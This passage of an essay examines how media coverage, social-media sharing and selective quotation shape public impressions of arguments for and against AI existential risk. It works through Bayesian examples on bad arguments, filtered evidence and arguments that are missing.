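This is a good reply if the question is which side gets more publicity, but funding doesn't necessarily produce careful objections to doom. A campaign against regulation can focus on jobs or competition with China without mentioning extinction. A company has little reason to pay someone for five years to find the weakest step in Carlsmith's argument. So the public could hear a lot from people who want AI to go ahead, while most of the careful work still comes from people worried about it.

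Believers in AI doom can also have motives for exaggerating. In *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, Christopher King points out that someone who warns of doom may gain status or donations if others believe the warning. He adds that Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks the belief also benefits AI companies because it encourages people to invest in staying ahead of competitors. If she's right, the industry has reasons to argue both for and against AI doom.

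### What do newspapers report?

Newspapers have published much less about AI doom than about other dangers of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries by the kind of risk it discussed. In North America, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with risks to society, 32.9% with legal risks and risks to people's rights, and only 6.7% with existential risks. The share for existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%.

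A North American who picked one of these articles at random would therefore be seven to eight times as likely to read about risks to society as about existential risk. This may be one reason the "distraction argument" is so familiar, since newspapers print a lot about the harms that talk of doom is supposed to distract us from. But the researchers counted risks rather than arguments, so an article that mocked the idea of extinction could appear in the same category as one that took it seriously.

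What people read also depends on where they live and which newspaper they choose. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India. The share of articles about each category of risk differed between countries, except for privacy and security. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets stressed different risks and described them in politicised language. Two careful readers could therefore have quite different ideas of the typical argument about AI.

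Coverage of danger increased after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured this by searching articles for words that suggest danger. The share of articles containing at least one of these words rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words of warning became up to three times as common. These numbers may overstate how alarmed the articles were, because the words included "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm".

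The same researchers noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what those risks or dangers were. Readers of such articles learn that people are worried but not why, which makes it hard to judge whether an objection answers the worry.

However, a study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that newspaper coverage of AI was more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. The study examined *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All of these studies predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so existential risk may now get a larger share of the coverage.

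### Does social media favour careless arguments?

The best evidence about social media concerns politics and emotion, and is only suggestive about AI. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how Twitter chose which posts to show. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, putting first the ones each user was most likely to react to, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering.

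The team recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The team also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. This second feed already reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so differences between the two come from the ranking. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

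The ranked posts expressed more anger than those in the feed of newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, here in the feed of newest posts.) Among political posts, the difference was 0.75. The ranked political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each.

People slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but valued the ranked political posts less than the political posts in the other feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site. Facebook may have a similar incentive. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which reducing the toxic content people saw cut their daily time on Facebook by about 9%.

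Letting people choose what they see wouldn't solve the whole problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what each participant said they wanted to see, the feed became less partisan and less hostile. But this happened almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. If people treat arguments about AI the same way, a feed that followed their wishes would be calmer but would show them fewer objections to what they already believe.

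Another approach is to limit the reach of the most prolific users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to "super-posters" and to posts likely to be toxic. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months. People with this feed saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform.

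Neither Milli's team nor Northwestern's measured the quality of arguments, which can be good or bad whatever a post's tone. Milli's participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the team observed each feed at only one point in time. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research and dispute both that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content and that algorithms are largely responsible for what they do see.

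### How many people are behind the posts?

A feed can also mislead people about how many others hold a view. Claire Robertson, Jay Van Bavel and a colleague (2024) compared social media to a funhouse mirror because a small but vocal minority distorts what everyone sees. Their best-known figure is that the 3% of accounts that are toxic produce 33% of all content. Van Bavel discussed the idea on American television in Yang, Young and Vela's *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*.

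The figure comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), which labelled an account abusive if it had posted at least one toxic comment. These accounts made up 3.1% of all those that commented on Reddit and wrote 33.3% of all comments, toxic or not. Fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic. Because the paper defined abusive accounts this way, they wrote all of the toxic comments on the site, not a third of them.

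The figure also depends on what counts as toxic. The researchers used software that estimates how many people out of ten would find a comment severely toxic, and they set the threshold at nine. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with lower thresholds in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. With a threshold of five, 33.1% of accounts have posted something toxic.

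Lee and colleagues also asked 1,090 Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was about 41%, far above the 3.1% under the strict definition and still too high under the loosest one. Participants were much better at guessing how much of all content these accounts wrote. In the first of three surveys, they guessed 38%, close to the true 33%.

Someone who reads the same careless objection to AI doom every week might wrongly conclude that most sceptics believe it, when a few sceptics are repeating it. A small group does seem to produce most political discussion online. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes the rest as mostly passive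 observers. Nobody seems to have counted this for arguments about AI doom, so we don't know how few people write most of the objections.

### Which objections do people share?

Suppose sceptics have written 100 careful objections to AI doom and 900 careless ones. People share 1% of the careful ones and 4% of the careless ones, perhaps because the careless ones are shorter and funnier. An audience that sees only what people share will see one careful objection and 36 careless ones. Careful objections are one in ten of those written, but only one in 37 of those the audience sees.

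If a second round of sharing happens at the same rates, only one in 145 of the objections that reach the next audience will be careful, because each round multiplies the ratio of careless to careful objections by four.

As long as sceptics write the same mixture of objections and people share them at the same rates whether or not AI will kill us, one in 37 of the objections the audience meets will be careful in both cases. The audience could therefore be right to think poorly of the objections it has met, but their poor quality would not be evidence for doom.

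The same thing would happen to arguments for doom if people shared them in the same way. A doomer who compares the objections he sees on social media with the technical reports he reads at work will think his own side argues much better than it does, because only the objections have been through a round or two of sharing.

The 1% and 4% are made up. Studies of news and politics suggest that better material often spreads less, but they don't measure how much less for objections to doom. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of millions of posts across seven platforms, where lower-quality news tended to attract more engagement. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of nearly 3 million posts by news organisations and members of Congress. People shared posts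 about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. If careless objections were only twice as likely to reach the audience as careful ones, one in 19 of the objections it met would be careful, instead of one in 37.

### Why would being a good story count against an idea?

King thinks that, outside specialist circles, the most popular argument against AI doom is that it's ridiculous or sounds like science fiction. King found a respectable argument behind this objection, which depends on how ideas reach us, even though the objection itself looks like a fallacy, since some science fiction comes true.

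People pass on some ideas because they are plausible and others because they make good stories. We rarely hear of an idea that is neither plausible nor a good story. Suppose that of 1,000 ideas about the future, 200 are plausible and 200 make good stories, and that the two qualities are unrelated.

| | Good story | Not a good story |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 40 | 160 |
| Not plausible | 160 | 640 |

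If we hear every idea except the 640 dull, implausible ones in the bottom right-hand corner, we hear 360 ideas. Of these, 200 are plausible, so an idea we have heard has a 56% chance of being plausible. If we then learn that it makes a good story, the chance falls to 20%, because only 40 of the 200 good stories are plausible. If we learn instead that it makes a dull story, the chance rises to 100%, because we hear dull ideas only when they are plausible.

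A commenter objected that if looking cool has nothing to do with coming true, an idea's appearance in science fiction should make no difference. That is correct for an idea picked at random from all 1,000, since 20% of the good stories are plausible and so are 20% of the others. It's wrong for an idea we have heard, because hearing it was a reason to think it plausible, and that reason is weaker if we may have heard it because it's a good story. In this example, learning that the idea is a good story lowers the probability that it's plausible to the original 20%, but no further.

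The argument can work even if good stories are more likely than other ideas to be plausible. King thinks science fiction is a fairly good predictor of the future. Suppose 80 of the 200 good stories are plausible, with 200 plausible ideas overall as before. An idea we have heard then has a 62.5% chance of being plausible, and learning that it's a good story still lowers that chance to 40%.

How much someone should discount AI doom therefore depends on how they heard of it. A person who knows about it only from films has good reason to be suspicious, because film-makers choose ideas that make good stories. A person who heard about it from a dull technical report has less reason, because its appeal as a story probably isn't why it was in the report.

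The discount should also shrink as people examine the arguments for themselves. One commenter thought rules of thumb like King's are useful for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but that technical arguments should mostly replace them after that. Another thought this gave technical arguments too much credit, because Marxists probably had strong and intuitive arguments that capitalism would collapse, and they were wrong. King doesn't think the point settles much. He guessed in the discussion that the existential risk from AI was about 60%.

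Sceptics should be careful with this argument, because some of their own favourite arguments are good stories too. For example, the claim that doomers have reinvented religion is entertaining to repeat, which may be why so many people have heard it.

### Which examples do opponents answer?

Some people first hear an argument from someone attacking it, and the attacker chooses the example. King has seen people argue that AI progress is bad by pointing out how insane the supporters of "e/acc" are. E/acc, or effective accelerationism, is a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. People who first hear the case against doom this way may never hear of Grace.

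Quoting only the worst objection can make a side look much weaker than it is. Suppose we score objections for quality from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly, so the average objection scores 50. A critic who reads ten and quotes the worst will, on average, quote one that scores about 9. If the critic reads a hundred, the worst will score about 1. So a critic who reads more objections can give a more misleading picture. Likewise, a side that attracts more supporters will give its critics worse examples to quote, even if its average argument stays the same.

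This can happen even when critics are honest. A bad argument is quicker to refute, and a famous person's bad argument may need an answer because so many people have heard it. That is a good reason to reply to LeCun's comparison between fears of AI and fears of coffee. But if readers take the reply as a survey of what sceptics think, the comparison becomes a weak man.

Sharing probably adds to the problem. The study Hedrih describes suggests that posts about political opponents are shared more than posts about allies. If the AI debate works the same way, a sceptic's worst argument may reach more people through doomers mocking it than through sceptics who agree with it.

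Critics who try to choose examples fairly can still give readers a lopsided picture. Neither Barnett et al. nor Swoboda et al. were looking for the worst example they could find, but someone who read both would know the doomers' arguments from one ambitious book and the sceptics' from opinion pieces and interviews.

### Do readers allow for what they haven't seen?

Readers who know about these filters can correct for them and avoid being misled. In the sharing example, a reader who has seen one careful objection and 36 careless ones could divide the first number by 1% and the second by 4% to recover the original 100 and 900. In practice nobody knows the sharing rates, and many people don't seem to correct for selection even when they know exactly how it works.

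In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants then estimated the average and could earn more by being accurate.

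In one task, the first number was 150. For participants who guessed that the average was above 100, the computer revealed 110, 150 and 110 and hid the other two numbers. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers would give 130. The participants' mean answer was about 119.

A control group got the same information, but the computer showed them a 70 in place of each hidden number. Their mean answer was about 110. They could do the arithmetic when all six numbers were on the screen.

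Across the eight estimates each participant made, hiding the numbers moved people's answers, on average, about halfway from the correct answer towards the average of the numbers they could see. But about 60% of participants most often either gave the correct answer or ignored the hidden numbers completely, so most people weren't typically making half a correction.

Participants had to answer questions about the computer's rule correctly before they could start, so they knew it was hiding numbers. Enke thinks the hidden numbers often didn't come to mind. When he made the visible numbers harder to average, people neglected the hidden ones more, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. Telling people the correct answer after each round didn't reduce the neglect.

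Barron, Huck and Jehiel (*Everyday Econometricians*, 2024) also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other players' results. The neglect was more harmful when those players were more sophisticated.

Judging objections to AI doom is harder than either of these tasks. Nobody tells newspaper readers how the objections they see were selected, and a missing objection is harder to work out than a missing 70. But people may be more suspicious of a newspaper or a political opponent than of a computer in a laboratory.

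The most effective remedy in Enke's experiment was a simple on-screen note reminding participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see. It cut the neglect by about half.

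## Is a bad argument for a claim evidence against it?

Readers who know that careless objections spread easily will expect to meet many of them. A poor objection can still be evidence about AI doom. The strength of that evidence depends on who made the objection, what they knew and what else they could have said.

### Why a fool's argument is usually no evidence

In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known warning against treating a bad argument for a claim as evidence that the claim is false. According to LessWrong's summary of the idea, faulty reasoning doesn't produce "antitrue" conclusions that we can negate to find the truth. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random will be right about half the time. To be wrong nine times out of ten, he would have to know most of the answers and reverse them, and people who reason badly rarely know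 that much.

Yudkowsky later wrote another article with the same title, which the blog post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* quotes. His example is flying saucers. Many embarrassing people believe in them, but this is evidence against aliens only if real aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Otherwise we should expect just as many cults whether or not aliens exist, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

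Poor objections to AI doom may be slightly more informative than that. If the sceptics are right, there are presumably more good objections, and a few should reach the public. Let's say a typical objection is bad 90% of the time if the sceptics are right and 95% of the time if they're wrong. (All percentages in this section are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For someone whose p(doom) is 20%, the chance of doom and a bad objection is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the chance of no doom and a bad objection is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. After hearing a bad objection, their p(doom) should be 0.19/(0.19 + 0.72), or about 21%.

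Ten bad objections would raise p(doom) to 30% if each were separate evidence, but they rarely are, because people copy objections from each other and the same newspapers and feeds select them. If those filters remove nearly all the good objections, the chance that an objection that gets through is bad might be 98% if doom is false and 99% if it is true. Ten bad objections would then raise p(doom) only to 22%, even if each were separate evidence.

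A bad argument can matter more to someone who has been deferring to the people who make it. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* illustrates this with two respected Mormon archaeologists. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but the blogger would pay more attention to the second, because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first and a Mormon archaeologist might assert it whatever she had found. If many Mormons also believed the Zulu claim for religious reasons, the second archaeologist's paper would become less interesting too.

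The blogger concludes that bad reasons can cancel the support a claim gets from its believers, but can't make the claim less probable than it was before anyone asserted it. For example, a reader might lower her p(doom) from 20% to 11% because many AI experts doubt that AI will kill us. If she then learns that they would have accepted their reasons for doubt whether or not AI was dangerous, she should go back to 20%, but no higher. She has only stopped trusting those experts, but anyone who saw just the second step would think that bad arguments had nearly doubled her p(doom).

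She would need to be careful about that second step, because experts who agree with a poor reason in a survey like Field's may also have better reasons.

### What did the speaker leave out?

Even good evidence can mislead someone who doesn't know how it was chosen. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law he can say only true things, but he can leave out whatever he likes. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. He can make the buyer believe anything if she becomes more confident with every true statement and the box has enough features for him to choose from.

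In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares this arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines all the signs before writing down a probability. The inquirer's number depends on the signs, so it is evidence about the diamond, while the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid him more.

Yudkowsky also gives a simpler example. A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to mention. Here are three possibilities:

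| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Decided to report flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 89% |
| Wanted to report three heads, and picked three at random from those that came up | 59% |
| Reported every head and left out every tail | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. In the first case we have learned only about three heads, so the odds are 8 to 1. In the middle case we have learned little, because ten flips will include at least three heads 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads and 70% of the time if it doesn't. In the last case we have learned that three flips were heads and seven were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16.

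On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the same idea to someone telling us, during a war, that Russia has very good tanks. He supposes that a hundred aspects of war are as important as tanks. Two fairly evenly matched countries will each be better at some of them. If the speaker went looking for facts that favour Russia, we have learned only that Russia is better in at least one of the hundred, which we could have guessed. If the speaker is fairly unbiased and happened to come across the fact, we have learned about something close to a randomly chosen aspect, and should become slightly more confident that Russia will win.

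Suppose, for example, that Russia is better in 60 of the hundred respects if it is going to win and in 40 if it isn't. If you pick one respect at random and find that Russia is better in it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 50% estimate that Russia will win to 60%. A partisan of Russia can find an advantage to report in either case, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 50%.

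Like the partisan, a columnist who sets out to reassure readers about AI could find one respectable-sounding objection whether or not AI was dangerous. The same objection is better evidence if it comes from someone who studied one randomly chosen step in the case for doom and found a flaw in it.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns that filtering can easily become an excuse for ignoring everyone who disagrees. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to think the speaker is hiding further evidence for that side, so they have to deal with what he said, and the blue stamp still counts as evidence. We should be suspicious when we are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side.

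Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two biased sides, on the theory that one or the other will have a motive to mention any given fact. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less so for many-sided problems without obvious answers. It would also work badly if one side had spent far more time preparing, as Sempere suspects has happened with AI risk.

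### "I would have heard about it by now"

Silence can also be evidence on its own, apart from how it changes the meaning of what a speaker said. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studies this kind of reasoning in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). A New Yorker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can reject the claim without investigating, because the newspapers would have reported it if it were true.

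*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* uses this example and lists five conditions from Goldberg's work. When all five hold, the reasoning is reliable enough to give someone knowledge, unless the belief is true only by luck.

1. **A source exists.** Some person or organisation tends to report on matters like this.
2. **Its coverage is reliable.** It regularly finds out about such things and publishes them.
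3. **Enough time has passed.** The source has had long enough to discover the fact and report it.
4. **There has been silence.** The person hasn't come across any such report.
5. **The person would have received a report.** If the source had published one, it would have reached them.

The paper also describes a case where the reasoning fails. Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no good reason. Jim decides this is false, because otherwise he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The newspaper has had plenty of time to report the stops and hasn't, but its coverage isn't reliable, because in this example racial injustice keeps such stories from reaching Jim.

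Goldberg described a similar conversation of his own in the Illinois Times. He told a progressive friend that extreme poverty had fallen significantly around the world over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had received relatively little news coverage.

When the conditions do hold, finding no strong argument can be much stronger evidence than finding a bad one. Suppose a reader searches thoroughly for a strong objection to AI doom. Her search has a 30% chance of finding none if the sceptics are right and a 90% chance if they're wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The second figure is below 100% because people sometimes make strong arguments for false claims. If her p(doom) starts at 20%, the chance of doom and an empty search is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and the chance of no doom and an empty search is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24.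 If she finds nothing, her p(doom) should rise to 0.18/0.42, or 43%.

If she instead finds a strong objection, her p(doom) should fall from 20% to about 3%.

How much a failed search should raise a reader's p(doom) depends mostly on the quality of the search. Another reader spends an evening on social media, which gives him only a tenth of her chance of finding a strong objection. His chance is 7% instead of 70% if the sceptics are right, and 1% instead of 10% if they're wrong. When he finds nothing, his p(doom) should rise from 20% to 21%, the same as if he had heard one bad objection.

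### Would a strong objection to doom have surfaced?

Goldberg's first condition holds for AI doom, since philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers write about it. The second is doubtful for anyone who relies on newspapers, which give existential risk little space and would struggle to report an objection that takes a long essay to explain. Specialist blogs and journals cover the subject better, but they still miss the objections of doubters who moved on to other work.

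Whether sceptics have had enough time to find a good objection depends on what the objection would have to show. People have been examining the case for doom for years, so a mistake in its logic should have been found by now. But sceptics might need experiments on systems that nobody has built to find a good reason to think that superhuman AI will have harmless goals. Before the telescope, nobody could have given a strong argument that Jupiter had moons, so the lack of such an argument was no evidence that it didn't.

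The condition about silence is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what counts as a strong objection. If a strong objection is one that well-informed doomers find hard to answer, then a reader who has come across Grace's counterarguments or Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has already heard one, and the 43% calculation doesn't apply to them.

Neither of these refutes the case for doom, so the search for a refutation has still failed. But if the search is for a complete refutation, the percentages have to change, because forecasts are rarely refuted completely, even when they're wrong. If the chance that nobody would have found such a refutation is 85% if the sceptics are right and 98% if they're wrong, p(doom) rises from 20% to only 22%. To get 43%, we need a standard that sceptics would probably have met if they were right, but that nobody has met.

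The last condition is that the reader would recognise a strong objection if they received one. Some people wouldn't, perhaps because they're used to finding sceptics' arguments silly. If someone would rate every objection as weak, a long run of weak ratings is evidence about that person rather than about the objections. One check is whether they can name an objection to another of their beliefs that they find hard to answer.

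### The missing case for near-certain doom

Sceptics can use the same reasoning. They might say that if AI were almost certain to kill everyone, somebody would have made a rigorous case for it by now. Barnett and colleagues make a version of this argument when they complain about the parables in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Goldberg's conditions fit this search better. The people who believe in doom have worked on the case for it for years, they badly want to persuade others, and their arguments are easy to find. A commenter on *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* makes the general point that if many people have strong motives to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist.

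Doomers may be unable to give a rigorous case for doom even if they're right, because they're making predictions about machines that don't exist yet. Suppose there's a 40% chance they would have produced one by now if doom is true and a 5% chance if it's false. Their failure to do so then lowers a p(doom) of 20% to 14%. Using only this calculation, or only the one that led to 43%, fixes in advance whether the estimate falls or rises. A reader who accepts both, and treats the two missing arguments as separate evidence, should move from 20% to 32%.

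The missing case is a strong reason to reject near-certainty about doom but only a weak reason to reject doom itself. Doom could happen even if nobody can predict it now. But a person can't reasonably be 95% sure of it unless today's evidence supports that much confidence, and if such evidence existed, somebody should be able to write it down.

Doomers might answer that people can know things they can't prove. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance without being able to explain how. But we trust the doctor because she has often been right about patients, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligence. Doomers could also say that the book was a short introduction for the general public and was not meant to make the full case. That's a fair defence of the book, but then we should expect to find the full case somewhere else.

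### Faint praise

A weak argument can lower someone's belief in the claim it supports, and sometimes it should. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) explain how in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*. If a maths teacher writes a university reference that says only that James is polite and punctual, readers will doubt that James is any good at maths. Both qualities are good, but readers notice that the teacher hasn't mentioned his mathematical ability.

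The teacher's silence about James's mathematical ability counts against him if she would be more likely to say nothing when he lacks it than when he has it. Suppose a university thinks there's a 60% chance that James is good at maths. There's a 10% chance that his teacher would say nothing about his ability if he is good, and a 70% chance if he isn't. The chance that he's good and she says nothing is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the chance that he isn't and she says nothing is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. If she says nothing, the university should lower its estimate that he's good at maths to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 18%.

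But the reference might come from a tutor who hardly knows him, and who would say nothing about his maths 90% of the time if he were good at it and 95% of the time if he weren't. Because this tutor would probably say nothing either way, the university learns little from the silence, and the chance that he is good at maths falls only to 59%.

Harris and his co-authors had tested this in an earlier conference paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009). They gave 95 undergraduates at Cardiff University a made-up application to study mathematics from a student named James, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. One group then read a remark from his maths teacher that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart. A second group read the same remark from a personal tutor who saw him once a term. A third group read the teacher's glowing account of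 his mathematical ability, followed by the same remark.

The remark lowered James's ratings when it came from the teacher on its own, but had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. In the third group, participants had already raised their average rating to 77.5 after the glowing account, and the remark raised it further.

The third group's result bears directly on judging a case by its average argument. Harris and colleagues point out that if people formed opinions by averaging what they had heard, adding a weak point to a strong one should have lowered their opinion of James. Participants in many other experiments have averaged in this way, but these didn't. By the same reasoning, Hanania's claim that AI will be benevolent because reason and morality go together shouldn't count against his better objections. He has already given those, so the weak one doesn't suggest that he had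 nothing better.

The researchers also asked participants how likely the teacher or tutor would be to mention James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. The ratings that Bayes' theorem predicted from these answers correlated moderately (0.43) with the ratings people gave. Of the 62 people who read only the weak remark and answered these questions, 58 gave answers that implied some drop in their ratings of James. That includes most of the people who read the tutor's remark, although their ratings didn't reliably fall. The drop predicted for them may have been too small to detect, but the theory explained individuals' ratings less well than it predicted the differences between groups.

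A weak objection to AI doom works like the teacher's reference only if the speaker knows the subject well enough to be aware of better objections, wants to convince people, and has had a proper chance to do so. If senators asked the head of safety at an AI company why her new system won't escape human control, and she spent ten minutes telling them that people were once afraid of trains, her answer would be a good reason to worry more about that system. She should know about any tests that went well, she would have every reason to mention them, and nobody would have cut her short.

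Few public objections meet all three conditions. A columnist may not know any better arguments. A researcher who jokes about coffee on social media may know many, but he has little space and may already have made his technical case elsewhere. Alexander notes that someone who has written about a war at length can reasonably devote one article to Russia's tanks without repeating everything else. Motivated speakers also don't always lead with their best argument. One participant in a discussion included in *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes, observes that people like to start with snappy arguments or ones they're attached to.

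Another participant in that discussion worked out an example in which even fairly good arguments count against a claim. The arguments' quality scores average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it's false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate finds ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above both averages, and if he had picked them at random, their scores would be about 2.3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it's false. But the six he kept back must all have scored below 1.07. Each argument has a 54% chance of scoring that low if the claim is true and a 73% chance if it's false. Including all six reduces the ratio from 2.3 to 0.40, so someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 29% likely.

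If the advocate had found only six arguments and presented the same four, the ratio would be 1.29, and a probability of 50% would rise to 56%. The same speech can therefore be evidence for or against a claim, depending on how many arguments the speaker found. The notes offer this as a possible explanation for the "backfire effect", in which people who hear a correction become more confident in their mistake. A 2017 attempt to replicate one of the main findings on this effect failed. So the model may poorly describe how people react to weak arguments, even though its arithmetic is correct for how they should react.

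### How good is the best of a hundred attempts?

Ignoring the typical argument for a claim and looking only at the best one also has a problem, because the quality of the best argument depends partly on how many people have tried to make one.

A single attempt can be quite informative. The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that we can learn something even from someone who chose the conclusion first. Making a convincing argument is hard, and for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources won't manage it. If people can easily convince you of falsehoods, you're convinced by the wrong things.

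Suppose that 2% of attempts to argue for a false claim produce a convincing argument, and 10% of attempts to argue for a true one do. If one person tries once and succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 5, enough to raise the claim's probability from 20% to 56%. Now suppose a hundred people try independently and we hear only the most convincing argument. The chance of at least one success is 87% if the claim is false (1 − 0.98^100) and more than 99.99% if it's true (1 − 0.90^100). The likelihood ratio is now about 1.15, which raises the probability from 20% to only 22%.

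A hundred failures, however, would be very strong evidence against the claim. They would happen 13% of the time if it were false, but only about once in 38,000 times if it were true. As more people try, a success becomes weaker evidence for the claim, and failure by everyone becomes stronger evidence against it.

Counting all the convincing arguments would be better than looking only at the best one. On the same assumptions, five convincing arguments in a hundred attempts would be almost no evidence either way. Ten would favour the claim by more than 4,000 to 1, and two would count against it by nearly 170 to 1. Both ratios are so extreme because they treat every attempt as independent. People who write about AI doom read each other's work, so a hundred essays may contain only five separate attempts. At least one convincing argument in five attempts would favour the claim by about 4.3 to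 1, close to the ratio for a single attempt.

We don't know how many attempts either side has made, or how many of them were independent. Carlsmith's argument for taking doom seriously and Grace's argument against the basic case are both impressive, but many people on both sides have tried to write something impressive. A newcomer who reads only one of the two and finds it convincing should be less persuaded than if nobody had tried before.

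This matters less to someone who can check the argument instead of just noticing that it's convincing. If a hundred mathematicians try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the ninety-nine failures don't make the proof any less valid. Yudkowsky says much the same about the box, that a buyer who can examine it herself can add up the signs without worrying about what the arguer left out. With AI doom, readers can check some steps, such as whether a tidying robot made of reflexes would look for new ways to tidy, but not others, such as whether companies in twenty years will prefer to sell robots like that.

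## When should a view be judged by its best advocates, and when by its typical ones?

Someone who wants to know whether AI doom is likely should look at the strongest arguments on each side. Typical arguments are a better guide to questions such as which experts to trust or what a movement would do if it gained power. Critics often examine one kind of argument and then draw a conclusion that only the other kind could support.

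### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of somebody's argument, which a critic refutes instead of the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that critics can do something similar without distorting any argument. A critic who uses a weak man misrepresents the state of a debate by choosing a fairly weak opponent to answer, as Brian Ribeiro summarises it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008). *Don't Feed the Trolls* (2014), by Aikin and John Casey, describes another form, the hollow man, in which the critic makes up a silly position and attributes it to unnamed people, often with the words "some say".

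All of these turn up on both sides of the AI debate. Pinker's advice not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer is a straw man if he meant it as an answer to the usual case for doom, because that case doesn't depend on the computer being malevolent.

Narayanan and Kapoor think Scott Alexander, a doomer, misread them in a similar way. They had predicted that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to be as good as possible at forecasting, so there's no reason to think we have reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that their essay had a whole section denying that biology limits human ability. They meant that a well-trained team with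 good data and simple tools can already forecast nearly as well as possible. They also say Alexander was arguing in good faith, so a straw man can be an honest mistake. He could still ask why such a team should be anywhere near the limit, a claim they offer only as a hypothesis.

LeCun did compare fears of AI to fears of coffee, so a doomer who refutes the comparison is answering a real argument. The refutation becomes a weak man argument when the doomer concludes from it that the sceptics have no case. A sceptic who reads a poor argument for AGI in a newspaper, spots the flaw and dismisses the whole idea makes the same mistake.

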